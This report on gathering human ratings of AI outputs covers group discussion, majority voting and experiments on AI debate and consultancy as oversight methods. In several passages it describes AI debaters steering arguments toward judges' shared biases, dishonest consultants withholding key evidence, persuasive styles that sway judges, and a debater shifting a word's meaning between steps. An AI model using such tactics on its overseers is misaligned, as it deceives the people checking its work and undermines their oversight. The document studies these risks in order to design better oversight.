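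Developers can't reliably tell from recorded response times whether taking longer makes raters more accurate. People slow down when a question is hard, so slow verdicts may be less accurate even if slowing down helps. To measure the effect, a developer has to assign minimum response times at random.

The loss of output is easier to calculate. At 27 seconds per page a worker produces about 133 labels an hour, and at 29 seconds about 124, a loss of 7 per cent. The loss is larger for new workers, because their times with excerpts fell more slowly as they practised. In an earlier study, from 2007, giving reasons doubled the time, but the participants were a researcher and two students who marked individual words and phrases, possibly with more care than online workers take. If the time doubled to 54 seconds per page, output would drop to about 67 labels an hour.

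### Six quick verdicts or three slow ones

Suppose a developer has six minutes of rater time per question. A quick verdict takes one minute and a verdict with an extra step takes two, so the developer can collect either six quick verdicts or three slow ones. The developer records whichever answer gets more votes and breaks ties with a coin toss.

If raters make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability p, three of them reach the right majority with probability

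p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three raters are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. With p = 0.8, the sum is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90 per cent. Six quick raters who are each right 70 per cent of the time together reach 84 per cent. The slow step is the better choice here, even though it halves the number of labels.

| Accuracy of one rater, quick → slow | Six quick verdicts | Three slow verdicts |
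|---|---|---|
| 70% → 80% | 84% | 90% |
| 70% → 70% (step does nothing) | 84% | 78% |
| 40% → 55% (misleading question) | 32% | 57% |
| 40% → 40% (misleading question, step does nothing) | 32% | 35% |

With this budget, the step has to raise individual accuracy from 70 to a little over 74 per cent to make up for halving the number of raters. With many more raters per question, the figure approaches 77 per cent. The step helps most on questions that the typical rater gets wrong, because raising accuracy above 50 per cent makes additional verdicts useful again. The improvement in the last row comes from having fewer raters, not from the step, since three misled raters do slightly less harm than six.

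Real raters don't follow the formula exactly. Five independent workers who are each right 65 per cent of the time should reach a correct majority 76 per cent of the time, but the workers who gave only verdicts on web pages reached one 84 per cent of the time. With excerpts, the formula predicts 94 per cent and the workers reached 92. The calculation may therefore make slow verdicts look somewhat better than they are. Even so, three verdicts with excerpts came close to 90 per cent accuracy in about 87 seconds of experienced workers' time, while five without excerpts reached 84 to 86 per cent in 135 seconds.

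An added step reduces a rater's output by a smaller proportion when the task is already long. Thirty extra seconds would more than halve the output of someone who judges a web page in 27 seconds. For a rater who spends seven minutes questioning a model, as people did in Recchia and colleagues' first study, the same thirty seconds would reduce output by about 7 per cent. If developers collect only one verdict per pair of answers, a step that doubles the time per verdict leaves half of the pairs without any label.

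## Discussing a case with other raters

Developers who collect several verdicts on the same pair of answers usually keep the raters apart and count their votes. Letting raters talk before they vote can bring out a mistake that only one of them noticed, but it can also lead everyone to follow whoever sounds most confident.

Most experiments on group discussion deal with political attitudes, factual estimates and logic puzzles. In one recent experiment, people discussed a debate between AI systems. In a few others, crowdworkers discussed how to label pieces of text.

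### What raters learn from each other

Suppose three raters are comparing two answers about a tax threshold, and only one notices that answer A uses last year's figure. If she tells the others, she gives them information they can check. She might also point out that A's worked example contradicts its conclusion, which is an argument the others could have worked out from the text. If she says only that she is certain B is better, they learn how confident she is. If two raters announce that they prefer B, the third may go along with them without learning anything about the answers.

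*A normative theory of luck*, which discusses why crowds fail, describes two reasons for this kind of conformity. People may set aside their own view because they think others know more, or because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing. Deferring to others can be sensible if they reached their views separately. Suppose a rater thinks A is right with 70 per cent confidence, and two equally reliable raters both pick B. If those two decided independently, the odds on B are

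(7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3

which is a probability of 70 per cent, so the rater should switch to B. If one of them merely copied the other, their agreement counts only once. The odds are then 1, and the rater should be undecided. In a conversation it is often hard to tell which has happened.

### Shared opinions and private facts

People who lean the same way tend to lean further that way after talking, which psychologists call group polarization. In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) had French secondary-school students rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, first alone, then by agreeing on ratings in groups of four, and then alone again. The students began with mildly favourable opinions of de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable opinions of Americans. Discussion made both opinions more extreme, and they stayed more extreme in the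 final individual ratings.

One explanation for why discussion strengthens a group's shared leaning is that members mostly think of arguments for that side, so each hears new reasons for a view they already held. Another is that people want to be at least as committed as the rest of the group. Either could affect raters. If three raters all slightly prefer longer answers, discussion may turn this into a strong preference, and the group would have no differing opinion to correct it.

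Groups also neglect facts that only one member knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight favourable traits and the other two had four each. When every student read everything about the candidates, 83 per cent of groups chose the best one. Other groups had the same information between them, but each member saw only two of the best candidate's favourable traits and all of his unfavourable ones. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose him.

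These groups could have found the best candidate by pooling what they knew. But they mostly discussed what everyone had read, which supported their initial preferences. Raters are in a similar position if each has checked different claims in a long AI answer. A rater who has found an error may not mention it if the others have already agreed that the answer is good.

### When estimates move closer together

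*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* notes that averaging people's estimates cancels errors only if the estimates are independent and fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. Social influence can remove this benefit even if people don't talk to each other.

Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions on topics such as Switzerland's population density and crime figures. Each student answered every question five times and could earn money for accuracy. Between estimates, some saw the other students' answers or the average, and others saw neither. When students saw this information, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group average did not become reliably more accurate.

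The loss is most serious when a crowd starts out biased. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who see others' estimates move towards the most common values, so the answers cluster more tightly around a biased value. The crowd then appears to agree on an answer that may be far from the truth. The paper proposes using this effect to find better answers, by taking account of how strongly individuals resist influence.

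Social influence isn't always harmful, though. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect of social influence depends on how centralized the network is and how people's initial estimates are distributed. If everyone listens to one person, for example, the result depends heavily on whether that person is closer to the truth than the crowd.

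### When talking improves answers

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found that discussion made a crowd more accurate. The debates were conversations among the participants and involved no AI systems. The researchers asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each, and finally gave new individual estimates. The average of four groups' agreed answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 initial estimates.

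These groups talked for only about a minute per question, but they could explain their estimates, while the students in Zurich saw only numbers. Someone who suggests 300 metres for the Eiffel Tower might explain that it looks about 100 storeys high, and the others can then question the height of a storey. The groups also didn't hear each other, so an error in one group couldn't spread to another. In a further experiment, Navajas and colleagues asked 100 students, in 20 groups of five, how their groups had reached agreement. The students gave the highest ratings to sharing arguments and reasoning together.

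Arguments help most when a right answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) used problems of this kind in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Many people say it's impossible to tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

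Trouche and colleagues gave people written arguments against their own answers, without any sign of how confident the writer was. Many people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one. In further experiments with groups, confidence could not explain who persuaded whom. Such discussion can greatly improve accuracy. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of people working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with 75 per cent of groups.

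For many AI outputs, a rater can't easily demonstrate to the others that a rating is correct. If a piece of code fails on an empty list, the others can run it and see. It's harder to show non-specialists that an answer about contract law misreads a precedent, and a confident but mistaken rater may be just as convincing as one who is right.

### What a majority vote does to accuracy

The usual alternative to discussion is a vote, which also helps on some questions and harms on others. If n raters decide independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

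C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k larger than n/2. Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick those k from the n. For three raters, this reduces to the formula already used to compare quick and slow verdicts.

The last column of the table shows an ideal discussion among three people, in which the whole group adopts the right answer if at least one member has it. The group's chance of success is then 1 − (1 − p)³.

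| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of seven | Ideal discussion among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 78.4% |

Voting lowers accuracy on misleading questions, whereas an ideal discussion raises it on both kinds of question, and most on misleading ones. Real discussions fall short of this unless raters can recognise the right answer when they hear it. In the worst case, everyone follows the first person to speak, and seven raters are no more accurate than one. On questions where each rater is right 60 per cent of the time, voting separately would have made the group 11 percentage points more accurate.

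The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the first and simplest of its kind. It assumes that voters decide independently and each have the same chance, above one half, of being right. A large enough crowd is then almost certain to be right. *Jury theorems*, a survey of the subject, concludes that this prediction of near-certainty is false in almost all real applications and has misled people about how large groups decide. For example, raters who have the same education and follow the same guidelines are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

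### Juries of debate judges

In the Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) applied this reasoning to AI debate. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, shares the concern that debaters could steer arguments towards a judge's systematic errors. As a partial remedy, he proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. He expects this to help when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but warns that it can make things worse when they share a bias.

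Suppose debaters steer the argument towards a subject on which one of three jurors is right only 40 per cent of the time. If the other two are each right 80 per cent of the time on that subject, the majority is right 77 per cent of the time. If all three have the same weakness, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single juror's 40 per cent.

Steering also changes which questions the jury faces. Suppose each juror is right 60 per cent of the time on four fifths of questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, which are misleading. One juror is then right on 56 per cent of questions overall, and a jury of seven on 63 per cent. If skilled debaters make four fifths of debates about misleading questions, one juror is right 44 per cent of the time and the jury of seven only 37 per cent. A developer who tested the jury on ordinary questions would conclude that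 seven jurors are better than one, but training could then make seven jurors worse than one.

Choosing jurors with different backgrounds may therefore matter more than choosing many jurors. Discussion could reduce the benefit of their differences if they persuade each other to make the same mistake, or increase it if a juror who notices a problem the others missed can explain it to them.

### An experiment with AI debates, discussion and voting

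In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate, discussion and voting with 507 people recruited online. They wrote ten questions on each of ten topics in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each question had one true and one false statement.

Participants first reported a general belief about their topic, such as whether anyone has ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. This let the researchers balance people who began with the right belief against those who began with the wrong one. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them and gave up. They also stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

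Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Each copy defended one of the statements over three turns of up to 100 words. Participants in the consultancy group instead questioned a single copy, which defended one statement, sometimes the false one. Everyone then chose again. One group that had read debates got a new question on the same general topic, to test whether they had learned anything that carried over.

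Two groups then discussed the question in an online chat and answered a third time. In the first group, participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes while a researcher posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to contribute. In the second, each participant talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, without being told who or what they were talking to.

| What people did | People | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
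|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then got a new question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then talked with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The groups in the table add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the stated total. The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent was the only significant change in the table after correction for the number of tests. Of the 92 people in that group, 19 moved from the wrong statement to the right one, and four moved the other way.

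Three of the groups read a debate under the same conditions until they gave their second answer, yet the share who were right at that point ranged from 54 to 63 per cent. This gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance, and makes it hard to conclude much from small differences between the other conditions.

### Did debate do better than consultancy?

Carro and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy and consultancy didn't, based on comparing each group with its own starting point. They report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and a significant change in one group but not the other doesn't establish a difference between them.

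The reported figures allow a rough comparison of debate and consultancy. After the debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after the consultancy. Chance alone would produce a gap of this size, about nine points, roughly one time in four. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives a stronger result. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 points with consultancy, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3 per cent of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. But about half of this difference exists because the debate group started ten points lower. It contained more people who began with the wrong general belief, so it had more room to improve.

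The experiment therefore favours debate over consultancy, but not conclusively. Their effects on confidence differed more clearly. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without making people more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68 and also improved accuracy.

### Why discussion added nothing

Talking with other people did not make judgements more accurate than the debate alone had. Of the 127 people in these discussions, six switched from the wrong statement to the right one and seven did the reverse. If people's judgements were independent, an average gain or loss of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely, but people in the same chat influence each other, so this estimate is less certain. Talking with the AI models went slightly better, with nine switches to the right statement and six to the wrong one, but this could easily be chance.

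Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 among those who discussed the case with other people, but their accuracy stayed the same. This could be a problem for developers who want to keep only confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues found that 61 per cent of all verdicts given after the debates were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with confidence of at least 75. If discussion moves more verdicts above that threshold without making them more accurate, the threshold becomes less useful.

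The earlier experiments suggest why raters had so little to gain from discussion. Everyone in a chat had read the same debate, so they had few private facts to share. The questions also depended on technical facts, such as how much energy a fusion reactor had produced, which non-experts could not prove to each other in a few minutes. And participants had already given two answers, which may have made them reluctant to change again. The experiment didn't vary any of these three factors, so it doesn't directly support any of these explanations. Discussion might work better among raters who have examined different evidence and have not yet chosen a side.

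### Voting on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also simulated majority voting. They combined verdicts that people had given separately, before any discussion, into 72 artificial groups of three people who had seen the same debate. They then calculated each group's majority verdict from its members' answers before the debate and again from their answers after it.

A simple vote counted everyone equally, while a confidence-weighted vote counted each person in proportion to their stated confidence, so one person who was 90 per cent confident could outvote two who were each 40 per cent confident.

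| Voting rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% (31 of 72) | 62.5% (45 of 72) |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% (33 of 72) | 65.3% (47 of 72) |

Both increases were statistically significant. Both columns show votes, so the 19-point gain between them measures the effect of reading a debate. The benefit of voting is the difference between groups and individuals after the debate. Across the three conditions that supplied the verdicts, 190 of 324 people, or 58.6 per cent, were right after the debate. If three such people vote independently, the formula predicts a correct majority 62.8 per cent of the time. The researchers found almost exactly that, so voting itself added about four points.

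Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more of the 72 groups, too few to show that it is the better rule. The voting percentages are not directly comparable with the 62.2 per cent after discussion, because they are percentages of groups rather than individuals. A fair comparison would have the same groups vote and then reach a joint decision.

Starting beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. After the debate, the simple majority was right 83 per cent of the time in groups where most members had begun with the right general belief, but only 42 per cent of the time where most had begun with the wrong one. The debate had helped the latter groups, which started at 19 per cent, but voting could not correct their errors because their members were still more likely to be wrong than right. Voudouris warns about this shared bias.

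The topics were unfamiliar to most people, and the researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them. Debate might influence people less on familiar subjects, where they hold firmer beliefs, and shared errors might be harder to correct.

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with panels of AI models as judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Copies in the minority gave up their answers much more often than those in the majority, whether or not those answers were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in panels of seven that combined several different models with different assigned personas. Increasing panels from three to seven did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any method. The models were told to hold particular beliefs, so the results may not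 apply to people.

### Crowdworkers who argue about labels

Crowdsourcing researchers have added discussion to labelling tasks, mainly to handle items that most workers get wrong. Their workers labelled text written by people, not AI outputs, but the work is otherwise similar to what raters do.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which workers label an item, some of them write a justification, and others reconsider their label after reading a justification from someone who disagreed. The task was relation extraction, deciding whether a sentence expresses a particular relation, such as where a person lived. Drapeau and colleagues report that the justifications improved individual workers' accuracy by 20 per cent, and that the system was more accurate than simpler voting methods at the same cost.

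Workers using MicroTalk could read an objection but not reply to it. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) instead matched workers who disagreed and had them argue in a live chat. In a comparison on relation extraction, the live chat raised average individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while MicroTalk's approach raised it by 6.8. On a task adapted from the word game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent after workers argued in the chat.

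These gains are far larger than the change of less than one point in Carro and colleagues' discussions. One likely reason is that workers labelling relations have the sentence and a set of rules in front of them. A worker who says being born in a city doesn't by itself count as living there can point to the rule. Matching only people who disagree also avoids spending time on discussions where everyone already agrees.

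Some disagreements persist however long raters discuss them. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann and colleagues, 2018) had workers discuss items from relation extraction and sarcasm detection tasks. Whether they resolved their disagreements depended on their initial level of agreement, the amount and quality of discussion, and the task and item. Two people can know all the same facts about a remark and still disagree about whether it is sarcastic. A majority vote would hide this, but when discussion fails, the developer can see that more labels are unlikely to produce agreement.

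### Discussing what AI systems ought to do

Discussion is hardest to evaluate on questions without ground truth. If raters change their minds about whether a model should answer a question about religion, there is no answer key to check whether their judgements have improved. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list plural and contested values among five obstacles to human supervision of AI.

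In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind held deliberative discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to find out what they wanted from language models. Participants considered model outputs and talked about their priorities and concerns. The researchers conclude that such discussion is a valuable way to learn about norms that people hold but may not have put into words.

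A rating form would probably miss much of this. Someone who marks an answer unacceptable might object to its tone, to the stereotype behind it, or to a machine giving advice on that subject at all. Each objection needs a different rule, and in a discussion people can say which one they mean. When someone else describes an experience with a similar answer, a participant may also recognise a concern they would not have raised alone.

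But if preferences form while people answer, they can also form while people talk. A group might discover a norm that its members already shared or polarize around one that a persuasive member proposed, and its final statement would look the same either way. *STELA* was designed to understand communities' views, not to measure how discussion changes labels. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign some members of the same communities to answer alone. They could also run several separate groups from each community. If those groups arrived at the same norm, one persuasive person would be a less likely explanation, although the choice of examples and the moderators' questions could still push every group in the same direction.

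### Which verdict to record

A developer who has raters discuss a case must decide when to record their labels. Suppose five raters compare two answers, A and B. At first three prefer A and two prefer B, but after ten minutes of discussion all five choose A. The developer could record the three labels for A and two for B from before the discussion, the five labels for A from after it, or a single consensus label for A.

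Only the labels from before the discussion are independent, so they are suitable for voting and for estimating how much raters disagree. However, they leave out anything the raters learned from each other. If a rater chose A for a bad reason and would have changed her mind after a colleague ran the code, her first label is a mistake that the developer knew how to correct.

Labels collected after the discussion include such corrections, but five of them may contain no more evidence than one. Five votes for A look much more certain than a three-to-two split, even if the two dissenters only gave in because they were tired of arguing. Developers should therefore record which raters talked to each other. Carro and colleagues similarly treated everyone in a chat as one cluster in their statistics, instead of as separate observations.

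A consensus label counts only once, so it doesn't exaggerate the number of independent opinions. But it removes any record of disagreement, and having to agree gives raters in the minority an extra reason to give in. This may be acceptable when the question is whether a program works, but when raters compare two drafts of a condolence letter, the most useful thing for the developer to learn could be that two of the five preferred draft B.

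Discussion also takes a lot of rater time. Five people who talk for ten minutes use 50 minutes of it, enough for 50 more separate verdicts if each takes one minute. When each rater is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among only 31 raters is right about 87 per cent of the time, and discussion would have to be very effective to match that. On questions where each rater is right 40 per cent of the time, the same vote is right only about 13 per cent of the time, so even a modestly effective discussion would be a better use of the time. Developers rarely know in advance which questions raters will usually get wrong. They could collect a few separate verdicts first and hold discussions only where raters disagree, as Cicero does, but this would miss misleading questions that everybody gets wrong.

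If raters label a case before and after discussing it, the developer can see what the discussion changed. When the correct label is known, the developer can count how many raters switched to it and how many switched away from it, and compare these counts with how many joined the majority. Some groups should discuss the case without recording a first label, in case recording one affects the result.

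## What the judge is asked to do in an AI debate

Researchers who run a debate decide what the judge can read, whether the judge states an opinion first and which debater speaks first. They also decide whether the judge may ask questions, when the debate stops and how the judge reports a verdict. Any of these choices could shift the verdict. The evidence comes from people judging AI-written arguments, debates between people, and AI models acting as judges.

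### What the judge can read

Debate is meant for questions that the debaters know more about than the judge does. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) created this gap with science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and the short passages the debaters quoted. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. Most sessions used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and the rest used copies of GPT-4.

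*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater, and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. The table shows how often human judges were right.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
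| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

The differences in the first and third rows were statistically significant, but the one in the second row was not. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 60 per cent of the time when a person did. A consultant that argues poorly for wrong answers can therefore make consultancy look safer than it would be with a more capable AI system.

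The arguments helped judges a great deal in Khan and colleagues' study, where judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Much of that help may have come from the quotations. In a further test with an AI judge, accuracy fell when debaters could not quote the story, and was highest when they could quote it but not argue. Studies by Si and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues similarly found that raters could use quoted evidence without the risks of a one-sided explanation.

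*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI models in place of human judges and covered mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate produced more accurate verdicts than having the judge answer alone. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, the results were mixed. This difference in access could also help explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from short exchanges of arguments, since their judges had 90 seconds to skim the text. A rater who compares two answers about tax with the regulations open in another window is more like those judges than like a judge who can't see the text.

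### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' story debates had little reason to favour either answer at the start. Before 91 per cent of the debates, they gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people with strong opinions, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

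The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views, chosen from 650 candidates. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then followed either three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o or three rounds of consultancy with one copy. In consultancy, that copy had a 50 per cent chance of defending the right answer. The models could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. Judges then gave a new verdict and confidence and explained their decision. The experiment produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies, lasting about 11 minutes each.

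| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Final gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

The 15.2 and 4.7 points, which Rahman and colleagues' summary describes as improvements, are the differences between final accuracy after debate and final accuracy after consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so it did not help mainstream judges three times as much, as the summary's wording suggests. The gaps differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. The 4.7-point gap could be due to chance. In an analysis that allowed for the same people judging several claims, the difference between the two groups' gaps could also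 be due to chance.

Most of the damage from consultancy came from wrong consultants who argued against judges who had started out right.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Mainstream judges right at the end | Sceptical judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 91% | 88% |
| Wrong | Agreed | 9% | 28% |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 78% | 72% |
| Right | Disagreed | 39% | 61% |

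From the table, judges who disagreed with the consultant seem to have been persuaded more often than they resisted, whether or not the consultant was right, although Rahman and colleagues say that disagreement often made judges resist. Debate protected mainstream judges from being persuaded of wrong answers. They moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of debates, compared with 23 per cent of consultancies. Among sceptical judges, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

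The researchers also measured changes in belief with a score that combined confidence and correctness. It rose when a judge became surer of a true answer or less sure of a false one. After debate, the score rose by about 15 points in both groups. After consultancy, it fell by 12.6 points among mainstream judges and rose by 6.9 among sceptical ones, although that rise could have been chance.

Debate was not clearly better than consultancy at correcting confident mistakes. Among judges who began with a wrong answer and at least 70 per cent confidence, 33 per cent switched to the right answer after debate and 42 per cent after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Among equally confident judges who began with the right answer, 13 per cent gave it up after debate and 27 per cent after consultancy. Debate seems to have benefited confident judges mainly by helping them keep right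 answers that a single adviser would have talked them out of.

Judges' general views about COVID-19 were also only weakly related to how accurately they judged particular claims. Sceptical judges started only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges, so this was a milder test of bias than the labels "sceptical" and "mainstream" suggest. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the general belief bore directly on the question, and people who started with the wrong belief did much worse.

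Every judge in this experiment stated a first answer, so we can't tell whether asking for one changed the final verdict. Michael and colleagues' judges also stated a probability before the debate and after each round, and the debaters could see it. That number could help an honest debater notice and correct a misunderstanding, or help a dishonest one see which argument was working. Researchers could separate these effects by recording some judges' probabilities without showing them to the debaters.

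### Speaking order and persuasive style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Judges earned a small bonus for choosing the culprit. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second.

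The first speaker's apparent advantage is large, but it may not come from the speaking order, because the experiment used only four stories and never varied the order within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. The first speaker won 63 per cent of verdicts in one pair and 59 per cent in the other. That fits an order effect, but the first speakers may also have had the stronger cases. A better test would use both orders for every story, with a new debate generated for each order because the later speeches reply to the earlier ones.

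Khan and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each round, so neither could reply to the other until the next round. They also randomized which answer came first. Human judges who read debates showed little preference for either position, while AI judges showed more. Michael and colleagues held back each speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and judges might have noticed.

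Liu and colleagues' experiment mainly tested whether a persuasive style could sway judges when the evidence in the story stayed the same. They gave one side of a debate one of four such styles, sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the other. Verdicts shifted towards the side with the persuasive style by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59 per cent of the time. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

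The researchers kept a persuasive version only if it changed at least one of six AI judges' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect in debates selected for persuasiveness, not the average effect of these styles. This selection resembles training, which would also favour whatever wins. The human judges were right only about 52 per cent of the time overall, so many were probably unsure. Style may matter less when the evidence clearly favours one side.

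Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so that the questions wouldn't prompt judges to look for it. The 88 people who correctly named the side with the persuasive style had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them from its influence, but people who had voted against a debater may also have been readier to call that debater biased. To find out whether a warning helps, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the judges before the debate. One reason to doubt that it would help is that the litigants studied by Babcock and her co-authors applied a warning about bias to their opponents and not to themselves.

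### Questions from the judge

Irving and Askell's informal trials suggested that judges do better when they can ask questions. Khan and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. Some judges read a finished debate, while others could question the debaters after each round. The two groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

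One possible reason is that in a debate, the opponent already asks most of the useful questions. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to discover what the consultant is leaving out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The judge's questions may still help in debates where the judge misunderstands the question being debated, as in Irving and Askell's example.

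AI judges didn't benefit either. Their accuracy fell in Khan and colleagues' debates when an AI model could question the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found no significant effect in preliminary tests.

The other debater can also ask questions, which may help with ambiguity. Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions, using a structure that Michael and colleagues describe as recursive. In a recursive debate, the debaters pick one disputed step of an argument, then a disputed step within that, and the judge rules only on the last one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a debater could define the same word differently in different steps. For example, a debater might use "heavy" to mean mass when claiming that a hammer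 is as heavy on the Moon as on Earth, then use it in another step to mean how hard the hammer presses on the ground. A judge who sees only one of the two steps would find nothing wrong.

Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination, which they trace to this line of work, avoids the problem. A debater can question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of what was said later, so it can't choose the meaning that has since become convenient. This is possible only with AI debaters, because a person can't be saved and restarted. Cross-examination is so far mainly a theoretical remedy, and the debate protocol that Buhl and colleagues favour doesn't include it.

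### When the debate stops

Khan and colleagues ended every debate after three rounds. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, and scored the judge by the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80 per cent for the right answer scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. Saying 50 per cent straight away always scores −1, while giving the wrong answer 99 per cent scores −6.64 before any penalty for continuing. Judges therefore do best on average by stating what they believe, and by stopping when they are unlikely to learn much from another round. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, but a leaderboard gave them a reason to care about their score.

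Debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds, and consultancies with people averaged 4.0. Judges reached the wrong verdict in about 24 of the 154 debates. In a quarter of these, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8 per cent, the judge had changed sides and then stopped before anyone could reply to the argument that had changed the judge's mind.

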